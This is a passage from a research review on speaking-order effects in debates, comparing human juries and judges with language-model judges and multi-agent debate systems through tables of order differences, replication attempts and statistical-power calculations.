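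With the labels A and B, GPT-3.5 chose the side in favour 389 times and the side against 253 times when the side in favour spoke last. When the side against spoke last, GPT-3.5 chose the side in favour 215 times and the side against 427 times. Speaking last therefore raised a side's share of the verdicts by about 27 percentage points, and the effect was similar with other labels.

| Labels (in favour/against) | Side in favour chosen when it closed | Side in favour chosen when it opened | Order difference |
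|---|---|---|---|
| A/B | 61% | 33% | +27 |
| P/C | 62% | 29% | +34 |
| 1/−1 | 37% | 11% | +26 |
| Pro/Con | 65% | 37% | +28 |

The labels mattered almost as much. Changing them from A and B to 1 and −1 cut the overall share of verdicts for the side in favour from 47% to 24%. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 also tended to pick the side named second in the question. GPT-4 leaned towards the closing side too.

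These figures compare different debates, not the same debates with the speaking order reversed. Last speakers on the site may have been more skilled, since they could choose their debates. Balancing the votes reduces this problem but does not remove it, because votes are an imperfect measure of who argued better. If last speakers were generally more skilled, they probably still argued somewhat better in the balanced set, which could account for part of the 27 points.

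### Newer model judges

Later models do not all share the same order preference. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested 20 model judges on 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. They counted the same model with more and less reasoning as two judges. Each model judge read the facts and one argument from each party, with no replies, and named the party that should win.

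Reversing the order of the two arguments changed between 11.2% and 57.8% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Eight of the 20 judges showed a statistically significant preference, three for the party placed first and five for the party placed second. A judge that answered at random, regardless of order, would change its verdict at most half the time, so the 57.8% figure suggests that position systematically influenced that judge. The lower figures may include some random variation.

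A judge that decides by position can also score well on resistance to persuasion. Suttle and Lillis measured persuadability by how much more often strong advocates won than weak ones, so a judge that always chose the party placed first would score zero. Reversing the order of the arguments exposes this failure.

The share of verdicts that change when the order is swapped does not show which position gains. If the party placed first wins in both orders in 20% of cases, and the party placed second does so in another 20%, 40% of verdicts change but the order difference is zero. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, reports the two groups separately. Its judges compared pairs of responses instead of debates. On average, they chose the response displayed first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and the one displayed second in 4.2%. Subtracting the first figure from the second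 gives an order difference of about −11 points, which favours the first position. The judges kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons.

Judges varied widely around this average. On the paper's scale, where positive scores mean a preference for the first position, the average was 0.14, but the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.48. The average score was also higher when judges assessed relevance (0.20) than when they assessed naturalness (0.06).

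Rahman and colleagues studied the effect of speaking order in debates about COVID-19 and climate claims. Whether the correct debater spoke first affected GPT-4o's accuracy more than Qwen2.5-7B's, even though GPT-4o is the stronger model. On the COVID-19 claims, the two models were almost equally accurate overall, at 69.8% and 70.7%.

A model may also judge arguments more accurately in some parts of a debate than in others. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) had four models rank the arguments in 19 debates from DebatePedia, an encyclopedia of arguments for and against proposals. They compared these rankings with scores from a formal method, in which supporting arguments raise an argument's score and attacks lower it. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement with the formal ranking and 0 means no relationship.

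| Position of the argument | Plain instructions | Worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the debate | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Second quarter | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Third quarter | −0.04 | 0.67 |
| Last quarter | 0.19 | 0.51 |

Worked examples improved the rankings throughout, but the models still did worse at the beginning and end than in the middle. The debates averaged only 13 arguments, or three to four per quarter, so the figures are imprecise. The figures also do not show which side benefits, because a model that misjudges the opening arguments may rate them too high or too low.

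Sanayei and colleagues then shuffled the arguments without changing which ones attacked or supported which. With worked examples, the agreement between Llama 3 70B's rankings and the formal ones fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The model had apparently relied on the natural order of the conversation. Rearranging a real exchange can therefore change who comes last and also make the exchange harder to follow.

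### Debates without a separate judge

Systems in which several language models, called agents, discuss a question often combine the agents' answers, for example by majority vote, instead of using a separate judge. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of these systems, found that 52.3% combined the agents' answers and 39.1% used a judge.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested speaking order in groups of two agents running a weaker model and one running a stronger model. The stronger agent spoke either before both weaker ones or after them. They used ten pairs of models and 798 multiple-choice questions from four reasoning tests. Each agent spoke once per round for four rounds and saw everything said before its turn. The group's answer was the majority answer in the last round.

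To measure influence, the researchers first had each model answer each question on its own. They then selected the questions where the two models disagreed and the group ended with one of their two answers.

| | Stronger agent first | Stronger agent last |
|---|---|---|
| Group adopted the stronger agent's answer | 79.84% | 58.83% |
| Group's answer was correct | 68.78% | 66.43% |

The order difference in influence is −21 points, a large primacy effect. Treating the 40 combinations of model pair and test as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly −25 to −17. Accuracy changed much less. Only about 45% of questions entered the influence comparison, so order changed whose answer prevailed on about 9% of all questions, and the stronger agent was wrong on some of those.

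Order affected influence less when the stronger model had a larger advantage in ability. Each additional 10 points of difference in the models' accuracy when working alone reduced the effect by about 4 points. The belief-adjustment model similarly predicts that order affects verdicts most when the two sides are close.

Agents that speak late seem to defer to those before them. When Xu and colleagues instructed the stronger agent to be less agreeable, its influence when speaking last rose from 58.8% to 68.4%, and the group's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 68.1%. Also making the weaker agents more agreeable raised the stronger agent's influence to 71.4% but lowered accuracy to 67.2%, apparently because the group lost some of the weaker agents' useful corrections.

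This design combines speaking last with being outnumbered. A stronger agent that speaks last has already read two messages from copies of the same model, which will often agree with each other. A debate with one agent on each side would show how much of the effect remains when neither agent is outnumbered.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found the opposite pattern. Their agents first answered independently, then each read all the answers in a fixed order and could revise its own. In groups of ten, putting the correct answers last raised accuracy on logic problems from 41.2% to 64.0% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 87.2% to 90.4% for GPT-4o-mini. It did not raise accuracy for qwen-plus, which was already at 94.0%.

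In another experiment, the researchers started with 40 answers on one side and added opposing answers to the end of the list. Adding 20 moved the outcome halfway to a reversal. The later answers had more influence whether or not they were correct. Because the researchers chose only a few questions, the experiment shows that a late minority can outweigh an earlier majority, but not how often this would happen.

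People using such a system do not know which answers are correct, so Zhang and colleagues proposed putting the answer with the most agreement last. This usually gave much smaller gains, such as two points for GPT-4o-mini on the logic problems. It could also reinforce a mistake that most of the agents share.

In the political debates described earlier, the first speaker's influence had mostly faded by the closing remarks. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* tested all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent, and another model rated their attitudes after each round. Speaking order significantly affected the average attitude ratings on abortion, climate change and gun violence.

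The first speaker's influence may have faded partly because the agents were told to make closing remarks. In a separate comparison, telling the agents that the debate was ending changed their attitudes, especially the Republican agent's.

### Why the results point in different directions

A judge reads a finished transcript, so its conclusions cannot change what the debaters wrote. An agent in a live discussion has to answer the earlier speakers, and the next agent reads that answer. If the second agent adopts the first one's view, the third sees two messages in favour of it.

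A majority vote strengthens this advantage. Suppose three agents debate for one round, and each of the two weaker agents has an independent 40% chance of adopting the stronger agent's answer after reading it. If the stronger agent speaks first, at least one of the others will agree with it 64% of the time, which gives its answer a majority. If it speaks last, the weaker agents may already have formed a majority against it, and they have no further turn to change their minds. Later rounds give them that chance, but those rounds start from a discussion that the weaker agents have shaped.

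Zhang and colleagues' agents were closer to judges. The answers on their list were already written, so changing the order affected only how the agents read them. By this report's definitions, that is closer to prompt position bias than to a speaking-order effect. The next table compares what the deciding models read in each study.

| Study | What the deciding model reads | Position with more influence |
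|---|---|---|
| Liu, Liu and He | A finished debate | Last |
| Suttle and Lillis | One finished argument from each party | Varies between judges |
| *PRIMEAPE* | Two finished responses | First, on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | A list of finished answers | Last |
| Xu and colleagues | A discussion in which it takes part | First |

Whether a model takes part in the discussion can explain why Xu and colleagues' results differ from Zhang and colleagues', but not why models that judge finished texts disagree with each other. Those disagreements must come from differences in the models, the material or the wording of the prompt.

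The political agents also took part in a live discussion, but each had an assigned identity that could make it return to its original position. The agents in Xu and colleagues' experiment had no side to defend and could adopt another agent's answer. In AI debate, the debaters must defend opposing answers, so the first speaker cannot win by getting its opponent to agree. Results from judges who read whole debates are therefore a better guide to AI debate than results from agents who vote.

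### Model judges as substitutes for people

Language models are poor substitutes for human judges in studying whether speaking first or last helps a debater. GPT-3.5 favoured the last speaker, as voters on debate.org appeared to. But in Liu and colleagues' Brown University study, the human judges appeared to favour the first speaker, while the model judges did not.

A language model can be about as accurate as people and still judge many debates differently. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, people and GPT-4o were each right about 70% of the time, but they gave the same verdict on only 67.9% of debates. Two judges with that accuracy would agree about 58% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. Giving the model a human judge's background and beliefs made it more accurate, but its agreement with people was no higher, at 66.1%.

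*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera et al., 2025) compared 23 models with human raters on 631 debate speeches. Larger models generally ranked the speeches much as people did, but strong models gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. The raters assessed each speech separately, so the results do not measure order effects. However, they show that a model can agree with people about which speech is better and still respond differently to its other features.

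Unlike a person, a model can judge the same debate afresh in the reverse order, as long as the prompt omits the earlier verdict. Researchers could therefore use models to find debates whose verdicts change when the order is reversed, then show each order to a separate group of people. They would also need to test some debates on which the models' verdicts stayed the same, because order may still affect people's verdicts on those.

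## How large the effects are and how often they repeat

There appears to be no published meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of judgments between two opposing cases. Without one, there is no agreed average size for the order effect and no estimate of how many null results went unpublished. Existing reviews cover related questions or describe results without averaging them.

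*Predicting Serial Position Effects* compares belief-adjustment experiments set in intelligence work with those set elsewhere and finds no compelling evidence that order effects differ between them. It examines the position of information in a series, not the advantage of one side over another.

Benjamin's review of probability judgments cites four experiments in which early signals outweighed those in the middle, one that found no such effect, and five in which the latest signals outweighed the middle ones. It gives no average size for either effect.

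Devine and colleagues reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries from 1955 to 1999, of which 136 used mock juries. They left out studies of individual jurors, which excluded most of the experiments on speaking order. They also left out unpublished work because its quality varied and it was hard to obtain. They list the strength of the evidence among the factors with consistent effects, but not the order in which the sides speak.

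Accounting research has the most consistent results. Kahle and colleagues found some mixed results, but Pietsch and Messier (2017) conclude that research on belief revision in accounting generally confirms recency effects. They add that several variables outside the belief-adjustment model can weaken these effects. The accounting studies mostly concern good and bad news about one company rather than arguments between two advocates who answer each other.

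### Attempts to repeat earlier findings

The best-known primacy effect concerns impressions of people. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch reported that a list of someone's traits leaves a better impression when the good traits come first. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Asch's work. Two had mixed results and one failed, but the failed attempt tested a different claim, that warmth matters more than other traits, so it is not evidence against an order effect.

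People typically rate someone described as "fun, witty, and vicious" more favourably than someone described by the same words in reverse. In *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, Sullivan (2019) found a small primacy effect, but no evidence that it arises because listeners expect speakers to put the most important information first.

A study with more natural material found no primacy. In *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception*, Wiedenroth, Wessels and Leising had 1,395 people judge videos of 200 others in ten situations. They registered their analyses in advance. According to Such Science's *New study questions whether first impressions matter as much as people think*, later judgments predicted a person's overall impression better than early ones did.

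The recency effect among physicians, described earlier, has also failed to reappear. According to Wojciechowski and colleagues, Heard, Rakow and Foulsham re-examined the task in 2018 and found no order effect. Heard's team had changed the format of the information, and they suspected that the original experiment had created an anchor by asking for an initial judgment. Their result therefore suggests that the effect depends on the procedure, not that the original finding was a fluke.

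*Forget the Folk* reports two studies in which people read an argument for free will and an argument for determinism, the view that earlier causes fix every event. More people gave answers that reconciled the two when the free-will argument came first. The second study only partly replicated the first, and pooling them gave a correlation of 0.14 (p = 0.058). If about half of people give reconciling answers, that correlation means a difference of about 13 percentage points between the two orders, which is large enough to matter if it is real.

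The results of the homeopathy experiments were more consistent, with the same recency effect appearing in all three. However, the effect depended on the question asked between the messages, so the researchers replicated it only under that procedure.

### The main studies on one scale

The table covers studies of human judges that allow a comparison between two orders. Positive differences mean recency. Differences in verdicts are in percentage points, and differences in ratings are in percent of the scale. For prison sentences, the reported interval implies a standard deviation of about 25 months. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation corresponds to about 4 percentage points in verdicts near an even split.

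The last column shows whether the result matched a prediction made before the study. "1992 model" means the prediction comes from the belief-adjustment model, assuming the material was complex in studies where people judged only at the end. Matching this model is a weaker test than matching a preregistered prediction, because the model's definition of complexity is loose.

| Study | People | Order difference | Direction | Predicted in advance? |
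|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engel and colleagues, second experiment | 208 | +26 (verdicts) | Recency | Yes, 1992 model |
| Qiao and Lagnado, first experiment, answers after every item | Part of 159 | +19 (ratings) | Recency | Yes, 1992 model |
| Homeopathy experiments with a question between the messages | Part of 1,124 | +15 to +18 (verdicts) | Recency | Yes, preregistered in the third |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues, all groups | 120 | +15 (ratings) | Recency | Yes, 1992 model, but not preregistered |
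| Wang and colleagues, before training | 140 | +9 (ratings) | Recency | Yes, 1992 model |
| Physicians' diagnosis | 315 | +8 (ratings) | Recency | Yes, 1992 model |
| *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation* | 32 | +8 (ratings) | Recency | Yes, 1992 model |
| Imhoff and Nickolaus | 475 | 0, give or take 7 (sentences) | None | No, 1992 model predicts recency |
| Maegherman and colleagues | 407 | Not significant (verdicts) | None in verdicts, recency in ratings | No, researchers predicted primacy |
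| Liu and colleagues | 369 | −21.5 (verdicts) | Primacy | No, order was not a preregistered hypothesis |

Recency is the most common result, usually between 8 and 26 points. The only large primacy effect comes from the study that showed each story in only one order. The studies in the table are not a random sample of all experiments, because many older ones, including several that found primacy, did not report results in a form that allows this comparison, so an average of the table would look more precise than it is.

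Order can also affect verdicts more than ratings. In Engel and colleagues' second experiment, among participants who stated a leaning halfway through, the estimated probability of guilt differed by 11 points between the two opposite orders, while the conviction rate differed by 25 points. Many people were close to the threshold for conviction, so a moderate change in belief changed a large share of verdicts. A rating difference of 8% could therefore matter more in a close case than its size suggests.

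Ten studies with different procedures are too few for a useful check for publication bias, the tendency for significant results to be published more often than null ones. When this bias is present, small published studies usually report larger effects than big ones, because only a large effect is significant in a small sample. The table does not show this pattern, since the smallest study reports one of the smaller effects and the two largest single experiments found no difference in verdicts or sentences.

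Language models show order effects of similar size in both directions, with recency in GPT-3.5's verdicts and primacy in the discussions run by Xu and colleagues.

### How chance and choice can produce both directions

In most fields, selective publication exaggerates effects in the direction researchers expect. In research on speaking order, researchers can publish an effect in either direction and easily explain it, for example by attributing primacy to first impressions or recency to fresh memory. Selective publication can therefore remove results near zero and leave large effects in both directions.

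Suppose order has no effect at all, and 200 research teams each test it with 50 judges per order in an evenly balanced case. A result is significant only if the two orders differ by at least about 20 percentage points. By chance, about five teams would find significant primacy and about five would find significant recency. If only those ten teams published, readers would see large effects in opposite directions.

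Even if there were a true recency effect of 5 points, only about 8% of these studies would produce a significant result. Significant recency results would average about 24 points, nearly five times the true size, and about one significant result in eleven would wrongly show primacy.

Small samples are common in this research. *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing* found recency among 57 auditors who read two favourable and two unfavourable pieces of evidence. If half of them read the evidence in each order, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect was about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

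Researchers also often measure several outcomes and can choose which to report. Maegherman and colleagues measured guilt ratings, convictions and cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Order significantly affected only the guilt ratings. They reported all three results, but a less careful team could have published only the significant one. If order had no real effect, a study with three unrelated outcomes would have a 14% chance of at least one significant result, compared with 5% for a study with one outcome.

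The number of comparisons matters when interpreting the detective-story experiment. Liu and colleagues tested whether two outcomes were linked to readers' confidence or to any of four kinds of experience, which makes ten comparisons. Of the readers who said they knew detective stories well, 42% were right, compared with 58% of those who did not (p = 0.048). Ten independent tests would produce at least one result this strong by chance about 40% of the time. The p-value for speaking order was far lower, so chance is a much less plausible explanation for that effect.

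The preregistration for that experiment also left open whom to exclude, because it mentioned comprehension and attention checks without defining them. The final analysis added a limit on reading speed, which removed 29 of the 31 excluded readers. The exclusions did not create the order difference. Even if every excluded reader had given the verdict that most weakened the pattern, accuracy would still have been about 12 points higher when the culprit's accuser went first.

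Benjamin observes that papers about a particular bias often cover the existing evidence somewhat selectively, so a count of the studies they cite may be selective too.

### How many judges and how many cases

The number of judges that an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and treat results with p below 0.05 as significant. With different judges in each order, the calculation is:

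*judges per order = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

p₁ and p₂ are a side's win rates when it speaks first and last. The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. If the win rates are 47.5% and 52.5%, a 5-point difference, the bracket is 0.499 and the squared difference is 0.0025, which gives about 1,570 judges.

| Order difference | Win rates in the two orders | Judges per order |
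|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 47.5% and 52.5% | 1,570 |
| 10 points | 45% and 55% | 390 |
| 20 points | 40% and 60% | 95 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many participants. An experiment with 200 people assigned to each argument order, about the size of the larger mock trials, can reliably detect a difference of 14 percentage points but would usually miss one of 5.

Testing more judges on the same case does not show how large the order effect is in other cases. The Swiss judges in the experiment by Enescu and Kuhn, for example, all saw the same dispute, so the result may be precise for that trial but provide little evidence about trials in general. In the Polish experiment, which used six cases, the size of the order effect in each professional group varied significantly from case to case.

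Suppose the order difference averages +5 points across all disputes but varies between disputes with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even with unlimited judges, an experiment with four disputes would estimate the average only to within about 15 points either way, and it would take about 71 disputes to detect a 5-point average with 80% power.

Adding disputes can reduce the number of judges needed. With the same variation and each dispute shown in both orders, the experiment would need about 10,700 verdicts in total for 100 disputes, but about 4,900 for 200. Someone who only wants to know the order difference in one dispute does not need the extra disputes.

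### No effect, or effects that cancel

An average order effect near zero could mean that order rarely matters, or that it often matters but in opposite directions, so the effects cancel out. If familiar issues tend to produce primacy and unfamiliar ones recency, as *Serial position effect* suggests, an experiment that uses both kinds of issue could show no average effect even though order influenced most verdicts.

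The spread of results across cases can help distinguish these possibilities. In an experiment with 50 disputes and 100 judges per order for each dispute, the measured differences would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 7 points even if order never mattered. If half the disputes had a true difference of +20 points and half had −20, the average would still be zero, but the standard deviation would be about 21 points. Repeating the experiment with new judges provides a second check, because a real effect should reappear in the same disputes and in the same direction.

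To find out what causes a wide spread in effects, researchers need to change the suspected cause while keeping the arguments the same, as Petty and colleagues did when they grouped the arguments under labels. The test is much stronger if researchers predict the reversal between primacy and recency beforehand. If they instead divide people by need for cognition, verbal ability or experience after seeing the results, they may find by chance that one group shows primacy and another shows recency.

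Primacy and recency effects can also cancel out within one person's judgment. If a piece of evidence adds 20 points to the estimated probability of guilt when it comes first or last, but only 12 when it comes in the middle, swapping first and last would show no difference, even though both positions have an advantage. Only an experiment that includes a middle position would reveal both effects, and Benjamin knew of none designed to identify them.

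### Order compared with the evidence

Some studies measured how much people responded to the content of a case as well as to its order.

| Study | Change in content | Effect of content | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' diagnosis | Adding the laboratory tests | 23 to 27 points | 8 points |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | Reading an incriminating first half instead of an exonerating one | 40% of the scale | 15% of the scale |
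| Imhoff and Nickolaus | Changing one side's demand by 48 months | 13 to 18 months | 0.2 months |

In all three studies, content had at least two and a half times the effect of order. The comparison is rough because the Polish figure for content comes from ratings people gave after reading only half a case, and because a prosecutor's demand is not evidence. None of these studies gave one side a stronger or weaker version of the same evidence.

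Style is a closer rival. In the detective-story experiment, the rhetorical manipulations had nearly as large an effect as speaking first appeared to have.

Order may also matter less when the sides are unequal, as the small effect in McKenzie, Lee and Chen's experiment suggests. But Cromwell found no order effect when both sides were weak, so evenly matched sides don't always produce one.

The same change in the odds also shifts fewer verdicts when one side is much stronger. The threefold change in the second experiment by Engel and colleagues shifts an evenly matched side's share of verdicts by 26 percentage points, but shifts the share of a side strong enough to win about 90% of verdicts by only ten points, from 84% to 94%.
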